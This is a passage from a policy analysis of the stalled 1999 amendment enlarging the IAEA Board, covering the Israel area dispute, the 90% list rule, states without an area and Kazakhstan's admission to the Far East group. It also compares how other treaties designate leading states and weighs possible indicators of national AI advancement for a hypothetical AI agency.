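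In June 1998 Japan proposed an amendment that kept Canada's figure of 41 seats but left out the list. The IAEA's *Report of the Board of Governors on Article VI of the Statute* (1998) shows that governments could have started accepting the amendment at once, while the Board and the Conference worked on the list. Both bodies would have needed a two-thirds majority to adopt the list. Leaving it out made the amendment easier to approve but postponed the hardest question.

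By then the dispute over the Board's size had narrowed to a single seat, with some governments willing to accept six more members and others wanting seven. But in June 1999 the African Group asked for at least seven new seats and MESA asked for eight, while several Board members still saw no need for any. The Board gave up on making a recommendation and sent the Conference four draft resolutions, from its Chair, Pakistan, Slovakia and Morocco.

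All four drafts proposed a Board of 43 and distributed the 18 designated seats in the same way. They differed only on how to share out a few elected seats, mainly among Europe, Latin America, MESA and the Far East. So the governments had settled who would get the seats for advanced states before they settled the last few elected seats. The Conference adopted the distribution in Morocco's draft. According to Mayhew, the Conference's President said the process had "culminated in the resolution of the long-standing problem".

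### Israel and the Arab states

In 1996, when Israel belonged to no area group, the President of the General Conference read out an agreed statement that sovereign equality required every member to have a place in one of the eight areas. Iran and Pakistan objected that the statement was essentially an Israeli draft resolution from the year before. Morocco defended the statement, but its ambassador called South Africa's return to the African group after apartheid "a fine example" for Israel to follow.

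The Chair's 1997 list put states in areas "on the basis of geographical proximity". Israel therefore came under MESA, together with Iran, Iraq and Syria. To make this easier to accept, the Chair wanted an assurance from Israel before the Board adopted the package. Israel would say that it intended to work within MESA when it eventually sought a seat, and that it expected the same treatment as the area's other members. The Board would take this as an undertaking not to seek a seat for four years after the package took effect.

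Israel would thus have gained equal status at once but could have used it only later. The delay did not meet the Arab states' main objection, which was to Israel's inclusion in MESA. In July 1998 Kuwait wrote on their behalf that they could accept any solution that did not include Israel in MESA before "a just, comprehensive and permanent peace in the Middle East". Kuwait also asked that each area have the right to decide who could join it.

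The Chair argued that keeping a member out of every area was contrary to the equality promised in Article IV. The Arab states relied on the groups' established practice of choosing their own members, which makes practical sense because the members of a group have to agree on candidates and take turns. But if every group may refuse a state, nobody is responsible when that state is left out of all of them. Putting Israel in Western Europe, as a later paper by a group of interested states proposed, would avoid the dispute. Israel already belongs to the Western European and Others Group at the United Nations.

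### Why the list needs 90%

The 1999 solution was to make the list harder to adopt. In May, Miroslav Gregorič, the Slovenian ambassador who chaired the Board, suggested requiring 90% of the votes cast in both the Board and the General Conference, instead of Japan's two-thirds. According to a note to his text, four votes could then block a list in the Board and about ten in the Conference.

The Board's 1999 report reprints the reactions, which show how the rule was a compromise. The Council of Arab Ambassadors called it the best proposal so far, although two of its members had reservations. Israel preferred Japan's text but could accept the new one. Syria objected that a 90% majority would set a precedent in international bodies. It wanted the threshold to be two-thirds of all members, and it wanted the groups themselves to be primarily responsible for deciding who belonged to them. MESA wanted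 the list to require consensus in every affected area, and Iraq wanted unanimity.

The final text, which Slovenia formally proposed on 25 June, requires such a consensus only for later changes to the list, while the first list needs only the 90% majorities. MESA as a group therefore has no formal veto over Israel's admission, but its members and their allies can easily collect the votes to stop it. On the present Board, Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia would need only one more state to vote with them. In the Conference, 19 votes would block a list if all 181 members took part, and fewer would be enough if some abstained or stayed away.

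Once a list existed, the rule would protect Israel too. Japan's draft would have required a state's consent before it could be moved to another area. Under the adopted text, a member of MESA could block a consensus on its own removal, so Israel could not be removed against its will if it ever got in. If the first list put Israel in Western Europe instead, any MESA member could block a later transfer to MESA.

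According to an IAEA record of the Board's debate, MESA accepted the Slovenian text in September 1999, with reservations from Iran, Iraq and Syria. But it asked for a further assurance that Israel's assignment to the area would depend on the success of the peace process.

The rule lets any four Board members block the list for any reason, including reasons unrelated to Israel, so states that dislike the larger Board can defeat it without saying so. A 90% majority is hard to find on other subjects too. The General Conference of September 2026 adopted none of its five customary resolutions, according to Russia's mission in Vienna, as reported by RIA Novosti. When Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed, some replied that its existence would be too politically sensitive, and others that there were several drafts.

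### Seventy acceptances

A state accepts the amendment by completing its own constitutional procedure and depositing a document with the United States, which keeps the Statute's records. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2001) lists 21 acceptances by July of that year. The total reached 41 by the end of 2004, but acceptances then slowed. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) lists 68 by July 2025, when 120 were needed. Niger accepted in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* lists 70 acceptances as of May 2026.

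Meanwhile the Agency kept growing, and two-thirds of its membership grew with it.

| | Accepted | Needed | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | 47 | 96 | 49 |
| July 2025 | 68 | 120 | 52 |
| 2026 | 70 | 121 | 51 |

Since 2007, 23 more states have accepted the amendment, but the number required has risen by 25, so the shortfall has grown by two, to 51. Acceptances have come a little faster recently, with six between August 2023 and April 2026, or just over two a year. At that pace, the amendment would not have enough acceptances until about 2049, even if no new state joined the Agency. If nearly every country joined, the number required would rise to about 130 and the date would move to the early 2050s.

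Earlier amendments took far less time. The amendment approved in 1961 entered into force after about 16 months, the 1970 amendment after less than three years, and the one that made room for China after just over five. Seventy acceptances would have been just enough in 1973, when the Agency had 103 members.

Sorting the 70 by area shows where the trouble lies. The membership figures below are approximate.

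| Area | States that have accepted | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 25 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 16 | 23 |
| Africa | 10 | 50 |
| Latin America | 9 | 32 |
| Far East | 3 | 8 |
| MESA | 2 | 18 |
| SEAP | 1 | 10 |
| North America | 1 | 2 |
| No area | 3 | 12 |

Every Western European member has accepted, although the area would gain less than one seat. Africa and MESA would gain almost four between them, yet only 12 of their 68 or so members have accepted. Self-interest cannot explain this general pattern, though it does explain some individual cases, such as South Korea, which was the second state to accept, in February 2000, and Pakistan, which accepted that June. Many governments have probably never put the matter before their parliaments, since the amendment has no deadline and an acceptance has no effect until somebody solves the problem of the list. The Agency's legal office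 offers help with legislation, which suggests that it sees the obstacle as partly administrative.

The Arab dispute may also have discouraged states in MESA from accepting the amendment. Only two of the area's current members, Afghanistan and Pakistan, have done so. Four Arab states have accepted it (Algeria, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia), but all belong to the African area, which Israel was never going to join.

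Of the 13 designated members, Australia, China, India, Russia and the United States have not accepted the amendment, although the United States had recommended it in its reply to Iran.

Only about seven more European states could accept, so most of the 51 missing acceptances would have to come from Africa, Latin America and Asia. If every remaining African member accepted, that would supply about 40 of them.

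### States outside the groups

Several other states, like Israel, belonged to no area. In August 2023 Kazakhstan circulated a list of 17 states without an area, almost a tenth of the membership. They included several Pacific islands, all five Central Asian republics, and Bahrain, Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Nepal. Kazakhstan had raised the matter repeatedly since 2020. The IAEA's *Committee of the Whole Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2023) shows its delegate praising the African and Latin American groups, which had left nobody out because they asked only whether a country was geographically part of the area.

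On 29 September 2023 the General Conference adopted a Kazakh resolution on restoring sovereign equality, by 99 votes to two with 16 abstentions. It had 56 co-sponsors, including the United States, China and all members of the European Union, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023). The margin was large because the resolution did not require any group to admit new members. It only encouraged the groups to show "appropriate flexibility" and endorsed a Group of Friends, a set of sympathetic governments, to work on the problem.

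Under Slovenia's chairmanship, the Group of Friends drew up a paper proposing an area for each of the 17 states. In November 2024, under Argentina's chairmanship, it wrote a second note suggesting a temporary remedy. A group that had left a state's application unanswered would, once only, give up its right to nominate a candidate for one of its elected seats. The waiting state could then take the seat without joining the group.

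This plan had the merit of penalizing the group responsible for the delay, but it would have been awkward to apply. Article VI reserves area seats for "representatives of the area", so the Conference would have had to treat a state as representing an area whose other members had not accepted it. Mayhew reports that neither idea gained much support.

### Kazakhstan joins the Far East

In less than 30 years, Kazakhstan has been considered for three different areas. The Chair's 1997 list put it in MESA. The Group of Friends' paper proposed Eastern Europe, although Kazakhstan had been trying to join the Far East group since 2009.

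Kazakhstan had a strong case in one respect that the Statute mentions, since it produces more uranium than any other country. But China and Japan hold designated seats, so the other members of the Far East share one elected seat and a chance at a floating one. With Cambodia in the group, five states were taking turns, and each could expect to wait about five and a half years between terms. Adding a sixth state would raise the wait to seven years.

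South Korea had the most to lose because it was the most advanced state in the group without a designated seat. In a joint statement with Kazakhstan in June 2024, it supported Kazakh membership "provided that such accession does not affect its status" on the Board. Any new member would affect that status, so South Korea had promised very little. Kazakhstan complained about this in a paper printed in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2025). Kazakhstan had applied formally in May 2024 and had written support from China, Japan, Mongolia and Vietnam. It had heard nothing since September 2024, when Mongolia, then chairing the group, told it that the group was still considering the application.

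The same paper, dated June 2025, reserved the right to stand for the Board directly. Just before the General Conference that September, Kazakhstan announced that it would run against the Philippines for the Far East seat. The threat was serious because the Statute does not mention area groups. In a contested vote, the whole Conference would have decided whether Kazakhstan belonged to the Far East, and 99 states had recently voted for its resolution.

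The governments concerned negotiated a deal, partly on the floor of the plenary hall. The Philippines took the seat, and the group agreed to admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless one of its members objected before the Board's meeting in November. According to Mayhew, Kazakhstan reportedly asked for a separate decision on each country, possibly so that anyone opposed to its admission would have to object to it by name. Kazakhstan's admission became official on 21 November 2025. It was then the group's eighth member, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA* (2025), which does not list Kyrgyzstan among the others.

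Kazakhstan's success owed more to the threat of a public contest than to the 2023 resolution. The group had supported that resolution, yet it did not act on Kazakhstan's application for over a year. A small Pacific state could hardly make the same threat. Even Kazakhstan has gained only a place in the queue, and it might wait slightly longer under the amendment it accepted in 2019. South Korea would leave the queue for a designated seat, but the other five states would then share one elected seat, with an average wait of eight years.

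DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan advances sovereign equality agenda at the IAEA* names four other states that have joined a group: Bahrain, Brunei, Cambodia and Nepal. Twelve remain outside:

- Israel
- Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan
- Laos
- Fiji, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Tonga and Vanuatu

Only three of the 12 states (Israel, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan) have accepted the amendment, even though its list would assign all 12 to an area. The smallest states may have too little chance of a seat on the Board to justify the effort of accepting it.

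### Unfinished business or obsolete text

Supporters of the amendment see it as a bargain that governments made and should now carry out. South Korea told the Conference in 2005 that states should not behave indefinitely "as though there were no agreement". In 2023 Brazil called entry into force the only definitive solution to the problem of states without an area, and Germany and South Africa also backed it. Most of the states without an area take this view too, as does the Group of Friends. Supporters have reason to fear new negotiations, because the last ones lasted 22 years and nobody has since found a formula that more governments like.

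Critics reply that the formula no longer fits the Agency. Argentina told the Board in 1999 that the eight areas reflected "a world situation which no longer existed", according to an IAEA record, although it accepted the amendment three years later. Iran wants to rethink the Board's whole structure. The membership figures support part of this criticism. Under the amendment, 14% of Africa's members would sit on the Board, less than the 21% that seemed unfair in 1977, so the amendment is hard to present as a lasting settlement.

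Russia and India take a narrower position. India did not consider the amendment an immediate remedy for states without an area. Russia said that the two questions were unrelated and that the Agency could not wait decades to solve the more urgent one. Events have largely proved them right on this point. Five states have joined groups without the amendment, while the official list meant to place every state has made no progress. But voluntary admissions add no seats, and each one lengthens the queue in its area. They are also unlikely to help Israel, because admission to MESA depends on the same governments that object to Israel joining.

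Instead of bringing the 1999 amendment into force, states could replace it with one that gives Africa more seats and leaves out the list, so no 90% majority would be needed. But the 70 existing acceptances apply only to the 1999 text. A replacement would need two-thirds of the votes in the General Conference and then 121 new acceptances.

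## How other treaties define the leading states in a field

Five other treaties reserve council seats for leading states. Three govern United Nations agencies: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping. The other two are the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans nuclear test explosions but has not entered into force.

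None of the five contains a formula for ranking states. But the two arms control treaties, both from the 1990s, specify what kind of evidence should count, which the IAEA Statute does not.

### The five clauses

Article 7 of the *Constitution of the International Labour Organization* (2021) gives ten of the 28 government seats on the ILO's Governing Body to "Members of chief industrial importance". The ICAO Assembly elects a 36-member Council in three parts, the first for "States of chief importance in air transport". The *1948 Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, reprinted by the Centre for International Law (2020), has a category for states "with the largest interest in providing international shipping services". These states now have ten of the IMO Council's 40 seats, and states with the largest interest in seaborne trade have another ten.

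*Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention reserves 16 of the 41 seats on its Executive Council for the states with "the most significant national chemical industry in the region". The CTBT, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2019), reserves at least a third of each region's seats for states with relevant "nuclear capabilities". Given the number of seats the treaty allots to each region, that is at least 20 of 51.

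| Clause | Measure | Data | Comparison | Who decides | How often | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | Industrial importance | None specified | Worldwide | Governing Body, after an impartial committee has considered the question | "As occasion requires" | Yes, to the Conference of all members |
| ICAO | Importance in air transport | None specified | Worldwide | Assembly, by secret ballot | Every three years | None in the election rules |
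| IMO | Interest in providing shipping services | None specified | Worldwide | Assembly, by vote | Every two years | Questions of interpretation go to the Assembly, then to the International Court of Justice |
| Chemical weapons | Significance of the national chemical industry | "Internationally reported and published data" | Within each region | States of the region, then election by the Conference | Every two years | None specific to seats |
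| Test ban | Nuclear capabilities relevant to the treaty | International data and any of three listed criteria | Within each region | States of the region, then election by the Conference | Every two years | None specific to seats |

The ILO's method is the closest to the IAEA's, because in both organizations the governing body names the leading states. But a state that the ILO's governing body passes over can appeal to the ILO's conference of all member states, and the decision stands until that conference rules. The IAEA's General Conference cannot change the outgoing Board's choice.

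A right of appeal is more useful when the standard is one a court can measure. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee originally had to include the eight largest shipowning nations. In 1959 the Assembly left out Liberia and Panama. Both were among the top eight by registered tonnage, but foreigners owned many of their ships. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960 that registered tonnage was the test and that the Assembly had not followed the convention. A court would find it much harder to decide who has the "largest interest" in shipping, or whose nuclear technology is "most advanced".

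### India's claim to be an industrial power

At the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, Britain wanted permanent ILO seats for the five main Allied powers. Belgium's delegate, Emile Vandervelde, did not think that winning a war qualified a state to run a labour organisation. The Treaty of Versailles instead reserved eight of the twelve government seats for members "of the chief industrial importance" (Office of the Historian, *Chapter I.—Organisation (Art. 387 to 399)*). Gidney's *The Development Dichotomy* describes how India, then a British colony but an ILO member in its own right, challenged the first list of eight.

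A committee in London chose seven indicators. The leading country on each indicator received 100 points, and the others received points in proportion. Three of the indicators counted double. The table shows the scores of India and two of its rivals, calculated after the United States had decided not to join.

| Indicator | Weight | India | Belgium | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial population | 2 | 61.5 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
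| Horsepower used in industry | 2 | 10.7 | 12.1 | 6.6 |
| Merchant fleet | 2 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Length of railways | 1 | 92.3 | 14.9 | 7.9 |
| Industrial share of the population | 1 | 9.1 | 65.9 | 92.7 |
| Horsepower per head | 1 | 0.9 | 44.0 | 46.0 |
| Railways relative to area | 1 | 3.8 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| **Weighted total** | | **252.5** | **274.4** | **213.5** |

The ILO's first list of states of chief industrial importance included Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Switzerland and the United States. It left out India, although India outscored Switzerland. The committee had not had time to collect proper statistics before the ILO's first conference, in Washington in autumn 1919. Its British member later admitted that it had chosen states "popularly supposed to be of chief industrial importance". It picked Switzerland for that country's historic role in labour regulation.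 The American member opposed seats for India and Canada, at a time when Americans were complaining that the British Empire had six votes to their one.

When the United States stayed out, the Governing Body lent its seat to Denmark, which scored 119 points, less than half of India's total.

India also objected to the indicators. Edwin Montagu, the British cabinet minister responsible for India, argued that the ILO should consider how many workers its rules would affect. India claimed 20 million industrial workers, but the ILO left out artisans and most farm workers and counted only 8 million. With 20 million, India would have come fourth if the other countries' figures had stayed the same. It would also have come fourth on the original figures if only the four totals had counted, but the three ratios lowered it to eighth.

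Both sides had a reasonable case, because "importance" could refer to the size of a country's workforce or to how advanced its industry was. A body that regulates labour has good reason to listen to a country with millions of workers, but a large workforce does not make a country's industry advanced.

India took its complaint to the Council of the League of Nations, which then had the final say on the list. In August 1920 the Council refused to change the Governing Body before its term ended in 1922, but it ordered a review of the indicators. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini proposed eight new ones. They covered migration, net production, foreign trade and workers in need of international protection, each as a total and as a ratio. The reviewers preferred Gini's system in principle but kept the original seven indicators because they thought the available statistics were too poor for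 his. India itself had said that it could not accurately calculate its production.

They also combined the results in two ways. Adding up the points put India eighth, while using its rank on each indicator put it eleventh, behind Sweden, Czechoslovakia and the Netherlands. India's seat could therefore depend on which method was used, even if everyone agreed on the indicators.

On 30 September 1922 the League Council named Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy and Japan, the top eight states by points. Switzerland lost its seat. A newspaper report in Papers Past, *League of Nations*, noted that the British Empire now had three of the eight seats. Britain had backed India's claim and had an obvious interest in its success. But the indicators also helped India, which could use them to show that it ranked above a state that already had a seat.

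India nearly lost its seat under the same indicators twelve years later. The United States and the Soviet Union joined the ILO in 1934, so two of the eight states had to lose their seats. According to *Die acht Staaten von größter wirtschaftlicher Bedeutung im Verwaltungsrat der Internationalen Arbeitsorganisation* (1935), a German legal article, those two should have been India and Italy under a new calculation. Removing Italy, a great power with a permanent seat on the League Council, seemed politically unthinkable, and removing India would have deprived Britain of a vote it could practically control. The ILO's staff drew up four new indicators, which put Belgium in thirteenth place, and Belgium and Canada lost their seats instead. The Governing Body approved the new list by 24 votes to one, with Canada against.

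The ILO had legitimate reasons to replace the crude indicators of 1919, but it did so only when they gave an unwelcome result. Indicators do little to restrain a governing body that can change them after seeing which states would lose seats.

### The ILO's 1986 amendment

In 1986 the ILO approved an amendment to abolish the reserved seats, which by then numbered ten and still included one held by India. The amendment would double the Governing Body from 56 members to 112 and have governments elect all of its government members. It was still not in force in 2021, when the ILO listed the amendments that had taken effect.

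An amendment to the ILO constitution needs acceptance by two-thirds of the members, including five of the ten states of chief industrial importance. By 2021 more than a hundred members had accepted the amendment that would end the ten states' reserved seats, but only India and Italy among the ten had. Any six of the ten can therefore block the change even if every other member accepts it. The IAEA's designated members have no such veto over the 1999 amendment.

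### Russia's defeats at ICAO and the IMO

ICAO and the IMO let their member states decide by vote which states lead the field. On 27 September 2025 ICAO's Assembly elected Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States as the states of chief importance in air transport, according to ICAO (2025). Russia received 87 votes and needed 93, according to The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025). It had lost its seat three years earlier, when it received 80 votes and needed 86, FlightGlobal reported.

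Russia asked for another ballot both times. Its request in 2022 had some basis, because eleven states had held these seats until then, according to Aviación al Día's *Russia loses its seat on the ICAO Council* (2022), and ICAO's rules require another ballot if too few candidates win a majority to fill the available places. The Assembly's president called the situation "unprecedented". The Assembly did not accept Russia's request in 2022 or 2025.

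Russia's transport ministry complained that ICAO should not act on "narrow political interests". The vote is weak evidence of how important Russian aviation is, because states could vote against Russia over its invasion of Ukraine without giving a reason. But an election doesn't require states to pretend that they are judging a country's importance in the field, as the IAEA Board had to when it replaced South Africa with Egypt.

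Two months later, Russia also lost at the IMO, coming last of eleven candidates for the ten seats for major shipping nations, according to Peachey's (2025) *Russia fails in bid to return to IMO top table*. It received 87 votes, while the winners received between 141 and 154, according to Ships & Ports' *How Ukraine War Cost Russia Its IMO Council Seat*. Russia did keep its designated seat at the IAEA in 2026.

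The IMO's *Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, a history of the treaty, describes a past Assembly at which so many states wanted to be in the Council's top shipping group that choosing its members took several long votes. In 1993 the IMO's members agreed to enlarge the group from eight to ten, but did not settle how to measure a state's interest in shipping. A 2021 amendment would enlarge the whole Council to 52 members, but the Council still had 40 in July 2026, according to InterManager's *IMO Council, 137th Session* (2026).

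### Naming a source of evidence

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each region to base its choice on "internationally reported and published data". A government therefore cannot rely only on its own claims or on private assessments by its allies. A state that is not chosen can look up the same figures and challenge the choice. The ranking can also change as the industry does, without a treaty amendment.

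The clause is still fairly loose. It specifies a kind of data but no particular publication, and no way to measure a chemical industry. A country that makes fertiliser in bulk might have a larger industry by weight than a neighbour that makes medicines, but a smaller one by value. The reserved seats go to the countries with the largest industries only "as a rule", and the region must also take "other regional factors" into account. Under such a clause, African states could have chosen Egypt over South Africa in 1977 without claiming that Egypt was more advanced.

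The IMO's budget rules contain a stricter definition. In 1959 its first Assembly based part of each member's contribution on its fleet in the latest edition of Lloyd's Register of Shipping, at one share for every 1,000 tons. The rule left little to argue about because it specified the publication, the edition and the unit. It also discouraged exaggeration, since a state with a larger fleet had to pay more. Governments would want a high figure if it decided who got a seat, but using the same figure to set contributions would make exaggeration expensive.

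### A short list of criteria

The CTBT goes a step further by giving the regions a list of criteria. Each region must fill at least a third of its seats according to states' nuclear capabilities, "as determined by international data", together with all or any of the following:

- the number of facilities a state has in the treaty's monitoring network
- its expertise and experience in monitoring technology
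- its contribution to the organisation's annual budget

Each region decides which of these criteria to use and in what order. Africa, for example, must fill at least four of its ten seats this way. It could rank states by their number of monitoring facilities and break ties by budget contributions, while another region could do the reverse. The Conference then elects the states the regions put forward.

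States can agree on an order of priority more easily than on weights, because they don't have to decide how many monitoring stations are worth a given sum of money. The list's three criteria are also far more manageable than the IAEA's 70 or so unweighted indicators. Two of the three are easy to count, and both reward states for contributing to the treaty's work. IAEA members could never agree to reward contributions to their agency's work.

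The arrangement is weak because the states that would benefit from it decide the order of priority among the three criteria. A region could wait to see who wanted a seat and then choose the criterion that favoured its preferred candidate, much as the ILO did in 1935. It could also rely on expertise alone, which is the hardest of the three to check. The treaty allows it to consider "political and security interests" too, and has no rule for what happens if the region's members cannot agree. A region could prevent some of this by fixing its order of priority before anyone became a candidate, but the treaty doesn't require it to.

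The CTBT also settles two matters that the IAEA has not. An annex assigns every state to a region, with Israel and Iran both in the Middle East and South Asia. One seat in each region goes to the state that has waited longest for a turn, with ties broken alphabetically, so a small state would not need its neighbours' votes to join the council.

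## What could count as being advanced in AI

A treaty for an AI agency could name its sources of evidence, as the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties do, but its drafters would first have to decide what to measure. The United States builds more leading models than any other state and has the most computing power, yet it ranks 21st in the share of its people who use AI. Other states have strong claims to being advanced based on their chips, research or skilled staff.

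The IAEA collects reactor figures from governments. Most of the useful figures on AI come from research institutes and companies, and the companies that build the models decide how much outsiders can learn about those models.

### Building frontier models

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability at the time. A simple indicator is how many such models a state's companies and universities release each year. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a widely used list of "notable" models, chosen because they advance the state of the art, are historically significant or attract many citations. Using this list, the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 50 models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

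This count gives a breakthrough and a minor release the same value. OpenAI alone released 19 notable models in 2025. The yearly total fell from 119 in 2023 to 95 in 2025, although AI advanced quickly in those years. Comparing each state's best model gives a different result, with the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI. But developers can tune a model to do well on a known test, so an agency that ranked states this way would need tests that nobody had seen in advance.

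A threshold based on the amount of computation used in training leaves less to judgement. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Training one can cost as little as hundreds of thousands of dollars, so almost any government that wanted a seat could pay a contractor to train several. A higher threshold would prevent this for a while, but someone would have to keep raising it as computing became cheaper.

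Adding up the computing power that went into each state's models would give more credit for large models. An online dashboard by Poleg does this with Epoch's data and shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of the total. But leading American developers no longer report these figures, so Epoch has to estimate them from the hardware or the model's design, and sometimes only from the model's test results. A state that lost a seat over such an estimate would have good reason to dispute it.

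### Holding compute

Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models. Analysts often express it as the number of Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, that would do the same work. The world had the equivalent of about 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. That estimate breaks the total down by chip designer, not by country.

Epoch's data on individual clusters, which are large groups of chips that work together, are the closest thing to a national breakdown of computing power. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* adds up the computing power of the 482 clusters for which Epoch has both location and performance data. The United States has 77.6% of the total and China has 10.8%. This method would understate the share of a state that keeps its clusters secret.

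Counting data centres is easier but much less informative. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. Germany ranks above China because a small server building counts as much as a site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. A government could raise its count by getting operators to register each building separately.

Even good figures on compute would not show which states can build frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories. A state could host a great deal of AI compute without having a company able to train a competitive model.

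Some chips are also not in the country where they are recorded. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. An indicator based on import records would count such chips as Malaysia's. China would have little reason to correct the error, since claiming the chips would mean admitting that its companies had evaded American export controls.

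### Producing the inputs

In AI, the nearest counterpart to uranium production is producing the inputs that data centres need. The indicator would be a state's share of world output of each input. The table lists the main producers and draws on Stanford HAI, except for the entry on lithography.

| Input | Main producers |
|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google and Amazon (United States) |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) |
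| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Chip packaging and testing | ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (United States) |

These producers have a better claim to be technologically advanced than South Africa had as a uranium miner in 1957. Leading chips are among the hardest products to make, and TSMC fabricates virtually all of them. The producers are also harder to replace than a uranium mine. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It thinks that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

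Chip factories are difficult to fake, but a country's rank depends on which stage of the supply chain is counted. Nvidia designs the chips that account for over 60% of the world's AI compute but does not manufacture them. The United States is far ahead in design, while Taiwan ranks first in manufacturing. A treaty that referred only to "chips" would leave the agency to decide which stage to count.

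Electricity is the input most like uranium, because a state can produce a lot of it without knowing anything about AI. China generates more than twice as much as the United States. If the indicator were the electricity data centres use, the United States would lead, followed by China. But this measure would reward waste, since a state with inefficient chips uses more power to do the same work.

### Research and skilled people

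China's strongest claim is in research. The table gives shares of the world total from Stanford HAI.

| Indicator | China | United States | Europe | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Citations of AI publications, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | 19.5% | not given |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Citations of AI patents, 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% | 4.2% | not given |

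China receives six times as many AI patents as the United States, but American patents attract more citations. Ten years after publication, 44% of Chinese AI patents have no citations, against 19% of American ones. Patent counts are also easy to inflate, because a government can pay companies to file more patents. Citations are somewhat harder to manipulate, though inventors tend to cite patents from their own country.

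The publication figures cover only papers in English, and the database does not give a country for 39% of them. That share is more than twice China's, so the small difference between India and the United States is weak evidence of which country publishes more.

A narrower indicator is the number of papers each state has among the year's 100 most cited. In 2024 the United States had 46, China 41, Hong Kong 15 and Australia 14. Australia had only two the year before, so this would be an unstable basis for a seat. Hong Kong is part of China and could not have its own seat, but adding its papers to China's could count some twice, because a paper with authors in several places counts once for each. If more than five of Hong Kong's 15 papers had no author in mainland China, the combined Chinese total would exceed the American one.

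Stanford HAI's data on AI researchers and developers have a larger gap, because they do not cover China. The figures come from the company Zeki, which identifies these people from their published work. Zeki finds 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Relative to population, Switzerland and Singapore lead with about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants each.

These figures count skilled people by where they live, so they change as people move. The number moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, although the country still has by far the most skilled people. More skilled people leave India than move there. India would score higher if the indicator counted people by nationality, but an Indian engineer in California contributes little to India's own capabilities.

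### Use across the economy

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. Microsoft starts from usage data collected by its own software and adjusts for internet access, population and the market shares of different devices. The United Arab Emirates leads with 70.1%, followed by Singapore with 63.4%, Norway with 48.6%, Ireland with 48.4% and France with 47.8%. South Korea is 16th with 37.1% and the United States has 31.3%. The world average is 17.8%.

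Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who uses AI all day. It leaves out AI features inside office and business software, and it uses a regional average for some countries that have too little data of their own. Coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. China is unlikely to accept a ranking that depends on an American company's estimate of how many Chinese people use AI.

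Even an accurate figure for AI use would mostly show that a country is rich, well connected and willing to buy technology from abroad. A government could raise it by giving everyone a free subscription. There is still a case for counting use, because a society that depends on AI has a strong interest in the rules. Counting use can change a ranking greatly. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion piece in the telecoms trade press, ranks countries by how well they use AI in factories, hospitals and power systems. It places China first, South Korea second, Sweden third and the United States tenth.

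### Capacity to test models for safety

A state could count as advanced if it is able to judge whether a model is dangerous. An agency that wrote safety rules would need such states, so this meaning comes closest to the expertise that a governing board would use, but it also has the poorest data. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) ranks countries and measures responsible AI by counting papers at six academic conferences. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues concede that this does not fully represent a country's efforts and give it a low weight. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) compares countries' AI governance, which differs from this expertise because a state can have many AI laws and nobody able to test a model.

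One yes-or-no indicator would be whether a state has a public body that tests advanced models. The United Kingdom set up such an institute in November 2023. A year later, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission formed an international network of these bodies. China was not a member. This list is a poor way to rank states, because it counts an office with a few officials the same as a laboratory with a hundred engineers.

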